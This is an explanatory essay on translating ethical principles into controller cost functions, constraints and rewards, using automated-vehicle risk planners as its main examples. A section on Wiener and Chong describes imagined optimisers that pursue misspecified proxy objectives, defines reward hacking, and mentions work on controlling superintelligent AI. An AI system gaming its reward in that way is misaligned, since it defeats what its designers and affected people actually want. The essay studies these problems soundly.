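# Translating ethical principles into objective functions for controllers, and why it is hard

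## Controllers, objective functions and ethical principles

Control engineering is the design of machines that work toward a goal without a person commanding every movement. *Overview of the Field*, a chapter of a report on the discipline, defines control as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems". This definition covers fly-by-wire aircraft, set-point controllers in chemical plants and the protocols that route Internet traffic.

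Many controllers work by optimisation. Engineers write a formula, called the objective function, and the controller searches for the inputs that minimise or maximise its value. An ethical principle, such as that a car should not endanger pedestrians, has no effect on the controller until somebody expresses it in mathematics that the search can use. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, carried this translation through to a car's steering and brakes and found it, perhaps surprisingly, straightforward. That seems right about the form of the translation, but much less so about its content. Engineers can add a term for harm to the objective function and give it a weight, but the mathematics doesn't determine how to measure harm or how much it should count.

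### The control loop

A control loop has four parts: a machine (engineers call it the plant), sensors that measure what it does, a controller that compares the measurements with the goal, and the inputs through which the controller acts on the machine. In a car, the inputs are brake, throttle, steering and gear. If cruise control is set to 100 km/h and the speed sensor reads 96, the controller computes an error of 4 km/h and opens the throttle a little. The car gains speed, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. The controller needs no information about hills, because when the road begins to climb, the error grows and the controller opens the throttle further.

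A controller that measures errors and corrects them is using feedback. It can also use feedforward, acting before any error appears, based on a model of the machine and prior knowledge of the goal. Gerdes and Thornton describe control laws in general as a combination of the two. Drivers depend on control loops they never think about. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control Systems are Ubiquitous* gives the example of an engine, which may knock or stall if its ignition timing isn't properly controlled.

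A controller can act only on information from its sensors and its model. If a principle depends on something that neither captures, such as a pedestrian's fright, the controller cannot respond to it.

### Optimal control

Cruise control tracks one number. A car in traffic has several goals at once, and optimal control puts them into a single calculation. The method goes back to work on rockets by the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues. The designer attaches a cost to every moment of a planned motion, and the controller looks for the sequence of inputs with the lowest total. In general form, the controller must choose u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) so as to

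minimise J = Σ ℓ(x(k), u(k)) + F(x(N)), summed over k = 0, 1, …, N−1,

subject to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 at every step, with x(0) = z.

The symbols have these meanings:

- k counts time steps, and N, the horizon, is how many steps ahead the controller plans.
- x(k) is the state at step k, the list of quantities that describe the situation (position, speed, heading, the positions of other road users), and z is the estimate of the state right now.
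- u(k) is the input at step k.
- f is the model, which predicts the next state from the present state and input.
- ℓ is the cost of one step, F is a cost on the final state, and J, the total, is the objective function.
- g collects the constraints, each one a quantity that must not rise above zero. A speed limit of 50 becomes "speed minus 50 ≤ 0".

Gerdes and Thornton's first example is a car following a desired path. At N points the controller predicts the distance e(i) between car and path, and it adds up the squares. That alone can make for jerky steering and wear on the steering actuator, so they add a cost on every change of the steering angle δ:

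J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|

(The change of angle fits the general form if the previous angle counts as part of the state.) C₁ and C₂ are weights, multipliers that set how much each term counts relative to the other. Suppose plan A leaves the car 0.2 m off the path at each of ten points and turns the steering through 2 degrees in all, while plan B halves the error to 0.1 m but turns the steering through 10 degrees. The squared errors add up to 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. With C₁ = 100 and C₂ = 1, the total is 40 + 2 = 42 for A and 10 + 10 = 20 for B. The controller picks the lower total, plan B, so the car steers sharply and stays close to the path. With C₂ = 10 the totals are 60 and 110, so the controller picks plan A, and the car steers gently and strays further from the path. A weight can represent a real cost, such as the wear, or an engineer can simply adjust it until the ride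 feels right.

### Model predictive control

Limited computing power long restricted real-time optimisation to simple cost functions of a few variables. Better solvers have widened the range a great deal, and a common way to use them is model predictive control, or MPC. It runs in three steps:

1. Estimate the current state and solve the problem above over the next N steps.
2. Apply only the first input, u(0), and throw the rest of the plan away.
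3. Measure again one step later and return to step 1.

MPC contains feedback because each round starts from a fresh estimate. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), this makes MPC more robust than a plan that a controller computes once and then follows without feedback. The society also lists MPC's handling of constraints among the reasons the car industry is interested in it.

A car that replans ten times a second optimizes its objective each time, so any flaw in the objective affects ordinary driving, such as the gap to the car ahead and the room left for a cyclist, as well as rare emergencies. Anything that happens after step N, the end of the planning horizon, affects the plan only through F, the cost on the final state. If the designer leaves it out of F, it has no effect on the plan.

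### The learning version

MPC needs a model f that somebody has written or fitted to data. Reinforcement learning can do without one. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states s, actions a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a), a number that the controller receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The controller's task is to find the policy that maximises

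E[ r(s(0), a(0)) + γ r(s(1), a(1)) + γ² r(s(2), a(2)) + … ]

where E stands for the average over chance and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

This is the optimal control problem in other notation. The action is the input, the probabilities replace the model f, and a reward is a cost with its sign reversed. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the same approach in other fields, where operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility. In each case, people supply the objective and the method optimises it.

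A reinforcement learner starts with a poor policy, tries actions, collects rewards and shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more, often over a very large number of simulated rounds. It differs from MPC in two ways that matter for ethics. First, the basic MDP has no separate place for constraints, so everything the designer cares about has to go into r. Second, the reward shapes the policy only during training, and afterwards the policy runs by itself. The reward function shows only what training favoured, so an engineer who wants to know how the policy will behave at a crossing has to test it there.

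### Consequentialism, deontology and Asimov's laws

Philosophers commonly sort ethical theories into consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics (which focuses on the character of the person acting). *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) used this division to classify 48 machines that researchers had built or specified to take ethics into account.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong by their outcomes alone. In the maximising version given by Tolmeijer and colleagues, an act is morally good if it maximises well-being or utility. On this view, one should lie to a patient if the lie does more good overall than the truth. This resembles minimising J. Gerdes and Thornton state that if a cost function can capture the ethical implications of an action, then the inputs that optimise it produce the ethically ideal outcome. They place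 the optimal controller under act consequentialism, which judges acts one at a time, because the controller works out its inputs afresh for each situation. But a cost function must specify which outcomes count and in what unit to add them up, and consequentialism as such settles neither.

Deontology is the view that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their outcomes. A deontologist can hold that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. The counterpart in control is the constraint, which excludes a plan however well it scores on the objective function. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the same mathematics can express a physical limit, such as a car's turning radius, and a rule of the road, such as not crossing a double yellow line. The match is imperfect because a constraint restricts states and inputs, while many of the duties deontologists discuss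 depend on intention or consent, and a car has no variable for those. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that no single ethical framework appears sufficient for a vehicle.

The best-known attempt to govern machines by rules comes from fiction. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots Three Laws:

1. No robot may "injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
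2. Robots must do what people order them to do, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. Every robot must also keep itself in existence, provided that doing so "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

The exceptions rank the laws. The robot must obey an order only if doing so does not conflict with the First Law, and self-protection comes last. Like Asimov, Gerdes and Thornton put human life first, though they do not regard his laws as a complete ethics for a car. They also note that many of his plots come from conflicts in applying the laws. An engineer who tried to use them would have to decide what "harm" means and what the machine should do when no available action satisfies every rule.

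### Wiener's warning and Chong's column

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in living things and machines, worried about a machine that does exactly what its objective specifies. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from programs that played checkers. Such a program gave numerical weights to quantities like pieces gained and mobility, then played the move with the highest total, so it was a small optimiser. A learning version paused between games to work out which weights best fitted the record of wins and losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, it could play markedly better than the person who had programmed it.

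He then imagined two cases. In the first, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsalable bottles that the owner is ruined before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In the second, a military machine learns its strategy from a war game, since real wars are too few and too deadly to learn from. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

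Wiener's conclusion applies when a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in once it has started. They then need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is an argument about feedback, because a person who supervises a machine is also a controller and needs measurements early enough to act before the damage is done. A bad objective in a slow machine is often a nuisance that somebody fixes. Of Wiener's examples, only the checkers program was an observed result. The factory and the war machine are stories about what an exact optimiser would do, so their weight depends on how plausible the reader finds them.

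In April 2017 Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, raised a related worry in a column called "The Control Problem". According to *High-Assurance Control* (2017), the editor's introduction to that issue of IEEE Control Systems Magazine, Chong recommended that control theorists and engineers look more closely at the control problem of artificial intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Chong on the subject, almost certainly from the same column. Chong describes the problem as one of controlling future machines that are more intelligent and powerful than people and that threaten humanity's existence. He leaves open whether a remedy exists, and finds it "at least plausible" that his colleagues "have important contributions to be made to the control problem". Yampolskiy is more pessimistic and argues that the problem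 has no full solution.

In the quoted words, Chong extends an invitation without naming a particular tool. The same issue revisited a 1991 conference paper by Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and Ronald Williams, "Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control". If the title is right, control engineers already know a good deal about how learning machines treat their objectives, which is a reason to accept the invitation. Later presidents have stayed close to the subject, judging by the titles "Chatbots as Tools or Existential Threats" (February 2024) and "Safety in Controls" (August 2026) in the IEEE Control Systems Society's *President's Message* (2026).

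### From a principle to an objective

Translating a principle for a controller takes four steps. The duty to leave a pedestrian enough room can serve as the example.

1. Choose variables. The obvious ones are the distance between car and pedestrian and the car's speed, because the car can measure or estimate both.
2. Choose a form. The duty can become a cost that rises as the distance shrinks, a constraint that keeps the distance above 1.5 m, a place in a ranking of rules, or a reward that the controller learns from people's judgements.
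3. Set weights or ranks. Somebody has to decide how much delay to the passengers is worth another 10 cm of room, or that no delay ever outweighs it.
4. Optimise. The controller computes the inputs, or a training procedure finds the policy, with the best score.

The optimisation takes no account of the reasons behind the formula. If the formula's only protection for pedestrians is a minimum distance of 1.5 m, the car will pass 1.5 m from a child who is about to chase a ball, and its speed will be whatever the other terms favour.

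A proxy objective is the objective that the controller receives in place of what its designers want. For example, the number of bottles produced was a proxy for the factory owner's profit. A misspecified objective is a proxy objective whose optimum differs from what the designers want. The bottle count became misspecified once nobody was buying the bottles. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective while doing badly on the intended one. Wiener's war machine, which wins on points, is an early imagined example.

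## Writing a principle as a cost: weights and the sharing of risk

Gerdes and Thornton's path-following car trades off squared distance from the path against degrees of steering. These have no common unit, so the controller uses weights to compare them. With C₁ = 100 on squared distance and C₂ = 1 on steering, one more degree of steering adds as much to the objective as another 0.01 m² of squared error. The controller therefore turns the wheel a degree further whenever doing so reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 0.01 m². An engineer can defend this exchange rate by citing the price of a new steering actuator.

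An injury term is added to the sum in the same way, but there's no repair bill to base its weight on, and consequentialism doesn't specify the weight either. Gerdes and Thornton write that the fundamental challenge in both engineering and philosophy is to develop an appropriate cost function.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a car passes a cyclist along a stretch of L = 100 m at a steady speed of v metres per second. The pass takes L/v seconds. Suppose also that the probability of injuring the cyclist is k·v², with k = 10⁻⁸. (These numbers are purely illustrative.) The designer gives each second of travel a weight w_t and an injury a weight w_r, and the controller minimises

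J(v) = w_t·L/v + w_r·k·v²

As the car speeds up, the time term falls and the injury term rises. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel, that is, where the derivative is zero:

−w_t·L/v² + 2·w_r·k·v = 0, so w_r/w_t = L/(2·k·v³)

This ratio is the number of seconds of delay that the controller treats as equal to one injury. If the best speed is 10 m/s, the ratio is 100/(2 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,000), or 5 million seconds, which is about 58 days. If the best speed is 5 m/s, the ratio is 40 million seconds, or about 15 months.

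A check without calculus gives a figure in the same range. Slowing from 10 to 5 m/s lengthens the pass from 10 to 20 seconds and cuts the probability of injury from one in a million to one in four million. The extra ten seconds reduce the probability by 0.75 in a million, which works out at 13.3 million seconds per injury avoided. Someone choosing between these two speeds would choose the slower one if they valued avoiding an injury at more than 13.3 million seconds.

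Any speed implies a weight on harm, measured in seconds of travel time, even if nobody chose that weight deliberately. An engineer who settles on 10 m/s because the car feels right on the test track has set the same weight as one who calculated it. This assumes that the controller was free to go faster. If only a speed limit keeps the car at 10 m/s, the controller would otherwise have driven faster, so 5 million seconds is an upper bound on the weight.

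The speed varies inversely with the cube root of the weight on an injury relative to delay, so errors in the weights have a fairly small effect on the car's behaviour. Doubling the weight on an injury slows the car only from 10 to 7.9 m/s. Inferring the weight from the speed is much more sensitive to error, since a 10 per cent error in the speed shifts the weight by about a third. The inferred weight also depends on the risk estimate. If k is really 10⁻⁷, a speed of 10 m/s implies that an injury counts as much as less than six days of delay.

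The formula obscures a moral complication. The passengers gain the seconds, while the cyclist bears the risk without having been asked. In a market, both parties would have agreed to the price.

### Recovering the weights from a controller's behaviour

The cyclist formula can also be used in reverse to infer a price from an observed speed. Bontempi (2025) developed this idea into *Ethics2vec*, a method for controllers whose objective the user cannot see. The name follows Word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that similar words get similar lists. Ethics2vec represents a controller as a list of numbers, which a user can compare with the lists for other controllers or with their own values.

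The simplest case is a controller with two actions, braking and driving on. It computes a score for whether the object ahead is a person and brakes when the score passes a threshold. It can brake needlessly, at a loss L_FP (for "false positive"), or fail to brake for a person, at a loss L_FN (for "false negative"). A designer who minimises the average loss will set the threshold so that

slope = (L_FP/L_FN) × (P_N/P_P)

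Here P_P is the share of objects that are people, and P_N is the share that are not. The slope is the increase in correct braking per unit of extra needless braking when the threshold drops slightly. A user can estimate the shares and the slope from a record of what the car encountered and what it did, then solve for the ratio of the losses.

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 objects are people, and lowering the threshold slightly would make the car brake for one more percentage point of the other 9,900 objects and half a percentage point more of the people. The car would make 99 more needless stops and miss 0.5 fewer people on average. If the designer has put the threshold at the optimum, the loss from the extra stops must equal the loss avoided by missing fewer people, so missing one person counts as much as 198 needless stops. Bontempi tried the method on 20 simulated controllers, each built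 with a different ratio of losses, and reports that it recovered the ratios from test data. The estimate assumed that the scores follow normal distributions.

For a continuous input u, such as speed, the user names the risks that matter, r₁ to r_R, and measures how each would change if u changed slightly from the value the controller chose. If the controller minimises a weighted sum of those risks over T time steps, the weighted changes must cancel:

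Σ w_i · dr_i/du = 0, summed over all risks i and all steps t

With two risks this gives

w₁/w₂ = −(Σ dr₂/du) / (Σ dr₁/du), each sum running over the steps.

(Bontempi's printed formula adds the ratios of the individual steps instead, which doesn't follow from the condition when there is more than one step.) The cyclist calculation is the single-step case, with delay in place of the second risk.

Bontempi's driving experiment is a deliberately simple simulation. A car has to cover 250 km in four hours, an average of 62.5 km/h. Ten control laws, ranging from aggressive to careful, set its speed according to its position. The risk of an accident depends only on speed, while the risk of arriving late depends on the time and the distance remaining. Bontempi averaged the derivatives of the two risks over the trip and plotted each law as a point. Under the most aggressive laws, a little more speed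 would add a lot of accident risk and remove only a little risk of being late. A controller that is optimal at such speeds must give lateness a very heavy weight. Under the most careful laws, a little more speed would add hardly any accident risk and greatly reduce the risk of being late, so the implied weight on accidents is high. Bontempi gives the positions of the points but no numerical weights.

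The experiment shows that the method ranks ten invented drivers sensibly when the risk curves are known exactly. On a real road, somebody would have to estimate those curves from accident statistics, and the cyclist example shows that errors in them pass directly into the resulting weights. Bontempi mentions discomfort and traffic fines as further candidate risks, but a single equation can fix the ratio between only two weights, so with four risks, many different sets of weights would fit the same driving.

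I think it is harder to say what the recovered weights represent, since a controller built from rules of thumb may not minimise anything. Bontempi argues that a user who accepts the controller's behaviour accepts the trade-off it implies. His example is a car trained in the deserts of Arizona and then used in the centre of Naples, where it drives the same way but there are far more people to hit. An Italian driver who is content with it is putting a lower weight on human life than the designers intended. In terms of the cyclist example, k has risen while v has stayed the same, so the implied weight on an injury has fallen.

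### Dividing risk among road users

An exchange rate between delay and injury doesn't specify who would be injured. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that drivers face this question constantly, for instance when they cross a yellow line to give a cyclist more room and so move closer to oncoming traffic. In Goodall's view, any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. Adding up harms can hide such transfers. If automated driving cut deaths overall but more cyclists died, society might reject the improvement.

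Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes an automated car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts more risk on the cyclist, and moving left puts more on the car's passengers, who would be hurt worse than the truck's occupants in a collision. Every position in the lane therefore divides the risk between the cyclist and the passengers.

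*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes the most detailed attempt to write down a fair division of risk. At each time step the planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each would pose to every nearby road user. The risk R_i to road user i is the probability of a collision times the harm H_i it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1, taken at the most dangerous moment of the trajectory. Measuring harm is a separate problem. The planner sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk and picks the remaining one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. If no acceptable trajectory exists, it chooses among the others on risk alone.

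The risk cost combines four principles:

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B is the average of all the risks R_i. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle, and it is utilitarian, since it ignores who bears the risk.
- J_E is the average difference |R_i − R_j| over all pairs. It rises when some people carry much more risk than others.
- J_M is the greatest possible harm, max H_i, raised to a power γ ≥ 1. This is the maximin principle, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls and gives priority to the worst-off. It leaves probability out.
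- J_R is the sum of r_i·R_i, where r_i, at least 0 and below 1, measures how far road user i is responsible for the danger.

The responsibility term has a minus sign, so the planner gives less weight to the risk to someone who, for example, breaks a traffic rule. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them. The planner also assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility, however well they are driven, because their mass makes traffic more dangerous.

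Geisslinger and colleagues give J_B and J_R the same weight, w_B, so that the planner never raises a responsible person's risk for no benefit. But their preprint divides J_B by the number of road users, n, and does not divide J_R, which can defeat that intention. The two terms together multiply person i's risk by w_B·(1/n − r_i). With five road users and r_i = 0.3, that factor is negative, so these terms reward the planner for endangering the person. Dividing J_R by n as well fixes this. The simulations didn't test the responsibility term, so they couldn't have exposed the problem.

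The table uses invented values to show how the other principles interact when the car is between the truck and the cyclist. The values cover only the cyclist's risk from the car and the passenger's risk from the truck.

| | Plan A, nearer the cyclist | Plan B, nearer the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.00045 | 0.0005 |
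| Difference in risk, J_E | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Plan A wins if the planner considers only average risk. If it also counts the difference in risk, with an equal weight, plan B wins with a total of 0.0009 against 0.00115. Adding the greatest possible harm, also with an equal weight and with γ = 1, makes plan A win by a wide margin, because the harms of 0.6 and 0.7 are much larger than the risks, which are harms multiplied by small probabilities. Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the power γ to correct for the missing probabilities. The planner still picks plan A at γ = 15 but picks plan B at γ = 30, so this apparently technical correction decides whether the cyclist or the passenger bears more of the risk.

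### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the automated car's own risk, and with a standard planner that ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

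Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner kept the car's own risk at a close level and significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to these vulnerable groups fell by more than the car's rose, but it was still higher than the car's because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated accidents give weaker support. The total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are reasonable, but the main result still rests on estimated risk, which is the quantity the planner minimises. The simulations were also limited because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

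The choice of weights remains unsettled. Geisslinger and colleagues call their equal weights an example and want society to decide the values. Geisslinger later took average weights from a survey, and he describes them as a compromise rather than a consensus, because a consensus would require weights that everyone could accept.

In his measurements, the ethical assessment of risk made planning take about 145 per cent longer. Computing the ethical cost term, which weighs the risks once they are known, accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of the extra time. Most of the rest went on estimating the risks, including collision probabilities and harm.

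### Kirchmair and Paulo's objections

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo responded to the planner in a 2023 comment in the same journal, "Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms". According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), two of their objections are that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

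The principles can conflict, as the table above shows, but it is less clear that this counts against the planner. If they never conflicted, one of them would be enough, and a weighted sum is meant to handle criteria that conflict. Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted later in 2023, supports this defence. He argues that every principle, followed alone, seems counterintuitive in some scenario, so a planner needs several. However, this defence moves the moral decision into the weights, which the planner leaves open.

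The objection about context seems harder to answer. Rawls proposed his principles for the basic institutions of a society, where being worst-off means having poor prospects over a whole life. J_M measures the worst injury that one manoeuvre could cause. A maximin rule for manoeuvres might be defensible, but it would need a different argument from Rawls's.

There is a similar gap with a rule from the German ethics commission on automated driving, which forbids counting human lives against each other. Geisslinger argues that minimising casualties can be compatible with the rule if the programming reduces every road user's risk to the same extent, and that his risk assessment does this. But J_Risk doesn't enforce equal reductions. The average J_B falls whenever one person gains more than another loses, and in the simulations some groups gained much more than others.

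Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on the regulation of moral dilemmas in self-driving cars. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, its uncomfortable message is that the public has to decide whom the cars should save. On that view, leaving the weights to society is right in principle, but somebody then has to organise the decision.

### Collective risk

A planner also has to decide whose perspective to estimate risk from. An automated car might overtake a slower one through its blind spot and cut in ahead. The automated car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and can rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver, who hasn't seen it coming, faces a much less predictable situation. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore give each possible collision two risk values, one from the automated car's perspective and one from the other road user's. Each value is an expected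 severity, which combines uncertainty about the other party's movements with how bad a collision would be.

They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for considering risk only from the automated car's perspective and for leaving out such asymmetries altogether. The criticism holds for uncertainty, since Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does not estimate what other road users can foresee, but it goes too far on severity. Their harm formula assigns the larger change of speed to the lighter party in a collision, and it treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles.

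Tolksdorf and colleagues put the risks into a model predictive controller that also minimises deviation from a reference path and speed. They compare three costs. With N other road users, and leaving out a factor that varies the weight along the planning horizon, these are:

- egoistic: J_e = (w_R/N) · Σ (risk to the automated car from each road user)
- altruistic: J_a = (w_R/N) · Σ (risk to each road user from the automated car)
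- collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a)/2

The collective cost counts a unit of risk equally whoever bears it. It therefore resembles the Bayes principle, with no extra term for equality or for the worst-off. The weight w_R again sets a trade-off, this time between reducing risk and keeping to the path.

The test used 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 based on recordings from an American highway. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the altruistic and collective cars let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when others could predict its behaviour well, but otherwise slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind both.

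Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost reduced the risk cost per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the automated car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. It hardly slowed the car, which covered about 1 per cent less distance at the T-junctions than it did with the egoistic cost.

Pure altruism did worst overall. It exposed the automated car to high risk without consistently protecting others much more than the collective cost did. At the T-junctions, it also brought the car closer, on average, to the nearest vehicle than either of the other costs did. This suggests that ignoring the car's own safety is a poor way to protect others, which is plausible because a collision endangers both parties.

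A controller that minimises collective risk ought to score well on collective risk, so the ranking in these percentages is partly built in. The size of the exchange is more informative, with a small loss for the car and a larger gain for each of the others, but it depends on strong assumptions. Tolksdorf and colleagues acknowledge that models of how other drivers predict an automated car are still at an early stage, so they set the others' uncertainty by hand at a low, moderate or high level. They also assumed that other drivers' expectations centre on the car's actual plan, and the other vehicles never reacted to what the car did. The simulation therefore leaves out drivers who brake or swerve in surprise, as in the blind-spot case.

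### The owner sacrificed for others

A car that minimises total harm will sometimes injure its own passengers to spare other people. Gerdes and Thornton remark that society may see this self-sacrifice as virtuous, but owners are unlikely to welcome it. The 7.5 to 8.7 per cent in the collective-risk study reflects a milder form of this sacrifice, in which passengers bear a little extra risk on every trip instead of being sacrificed in a single emergency.

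Weighting the passengers more heavily can leave pedestrians with little protection, because hitting a pedestrian generally injures a car's occupants less than hitting another vehicle. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that society would accept cars that mainly protect their occupants, or that such cars would reduce traffic deaths as hoped. According to Geisslinger, EU legislation of August 2022 also forbids fully automated vehicles from prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside.

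Sales affect total harm, because self-sacrificing cars can't save lives if nobody buys them. The objection therefore matters to a defender of total harm minimisation even if it concerns sales rather than ethics. A cost function that covers only the next few seconds of driving omits this effect, however accurately it measures harm within those seconds.

### The helmeted motorcyclist

In Goodall's best-known case, which has the same structure, a car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is less likely to suffer a serious brain injury, so a car that minimises expected damage steers towards the helmeted rider. By the same logic, a car that has to hit one of two vehicles hits the one with the better safety rating. Goodall objects that this is inequitable, because one group consistently benefits while another loses. Gerdes and Thornton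 add that such a policy discourages people from wearing helmets and takes away the advantage of buying a safer car.

The fairness terms of the previous planners don't fix this problem. Suppose a collision would do harm of 0.3 to the helmeted rider and 0.6 to the other, and that the rider whom the car avoids faces no risk. The car would hit the helmeted rider under all three principles, because doing so gives the lower average risk (0.15 against 0.3), the smaller difference in risk (0.3 against 0.6) and the lower greatest harm (0.3 against 0.6). These principles compare the resulting risks without considering why they differ, so they miss the unfairness of hitting a rider because that rider took a precaution.

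Designers could leave helmets out of the car's harm model, as Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately do with age and gender. The car would then treat the riders alike, but the expected outcome in that one accident would be worse. Designers could also keep the consequentialist framework but apply it to policies instead of single acts. They would ask what would happen if every car used a given cost function for years, including the effect on helmet sales, and pick the function with the best results. This seems a better answer to the objection about incentives, but it requires a forecast of human behaviour that no car can compute on the road.

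In practice the car may not detect the helmet. Gerdes and Thornton noted in 2016 that algorithms for recognising pedestrians and cyclists were not completely accurate and might miss vital information such as posture, so they questioned the value of highly detailed calculations of accident outcomes. Better sensors weaken this objection, but they also make the helmet case more realistic, since a car can discriminate only on what it can detect.

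### Very large weights

A designer who thinks that no amount of comfort justifies a collision might give collisions an enormous weight, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that this works only up to a point. When some costs are orders of magnitude greater than others, the problem can become poorly conditioned, so that tiny changes in the data produce large changes in the solution. The controller may then command rapidly changing inputs or extreme actions.

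Suppose a degree of steering costs 1 and a collision costs 10⁹. If the estimated probability of a collision changes by one in a hundred million, the total cost changes by 10, as much as for ten degrees of steering. Sensor noise can easily shift the estimate by more than that between measurements, so the car may jerk the wheel back and forth for no reason. Rounding can also erase small differences in comfort when the total includes a large collision cost, because a computer that stores about seven significant digits can't register a change of 0.01 in a total of one million.

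Gerdes and Thornton compare the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. A large enough penalty can determine the decision however unlikely the event is. A car with a collision weight of 10⁹ would make violent manoeuvres with a cost of up to 1,000 to avoid a plastic bag that has a one-in-a-million chance of being a child.

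They conclude that a single cost function can't capture all the ethical considerations for an automated vehicle, and that avoiding collisions should be a constraint every plan must satisfy, however abrupt the steering. Costs are still useful for matters of degree. An automated taxi could put more weight on its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an automated ambulance could keep a wider distance from pedestrians and other vehicles, in keeping with the physician's oath to do no harm.

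## Defining harm in terms a controller can measure

An ambulance controller built to do no harm needs a number for harm, whether its designer writes the principle as a cost function or a constraint. Cars have sensors for distance, speed and acceleration but none for harm, so the designer must construct the number from those quantities. Asimov's First Law shows how much this involves. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm, and applying nearly every phrase requires a measurement or prediction that engineers lack or disagree about.

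### The First Law phrase by phrase

To apply the word "injure", a controller would have to predict how each possible input would affect a person's body. A car can predict whether it will hit someone and how fast, but the injury also depends on who the person is. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) cites an analysis of American fatal crashes by Leonard Evans, which found that when a man and a woman of similar age are driving the two cars in a collision, the woman is 28 per cent more likely to die. A driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as one of 20. A camera could estimate age and sex, though Goodall expects many people would find this disturbing.

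The law also sets no minimum level of harm. Goodall points out that, read literally, it rules out braking suddenly even to avoid a collision, because the passengers would suffer whiplash. A car might never leave the driveway, since traffic always carries some risk. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as thought experiments in design and includes psychological harm. In one story, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as injury. Gerdes and Thornton think a car that could calculate survival probabilities would be much harder to develop than the automated car itself.

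To recognise "a human being", a controller needs a classifier, a program that sorts what the sensors detect into categories such as pedestrian, cyclist and post. The classifier typically produces a probability, so the designer also has to choose the threshold at which a shape counts as a person. People can also dispute the definition. Clarke notes that a robot could work from a description based on skin colour, height or accent, which would let its makers decide whom the law protects. A camera doesn't detect species, so it can't directly apply the definition that robots in one Asimov novel settle on, all members of *Homo sapiens*. A modern classifier gets its definition from labelled images, so people who rarely appear in them, such as wheelchair users, may get less protection even if nobody decided to exclude them.

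The phrase "through inaction" relies on a distinction between acting and doing nothing. A controller always applies some input. A car that holds its throttle and steering steady at 100 km/h, for example, still covers 28 metres every second. The designer therefore has to decide which input counts as doing nothing and which alternatives the controller could have chosen.

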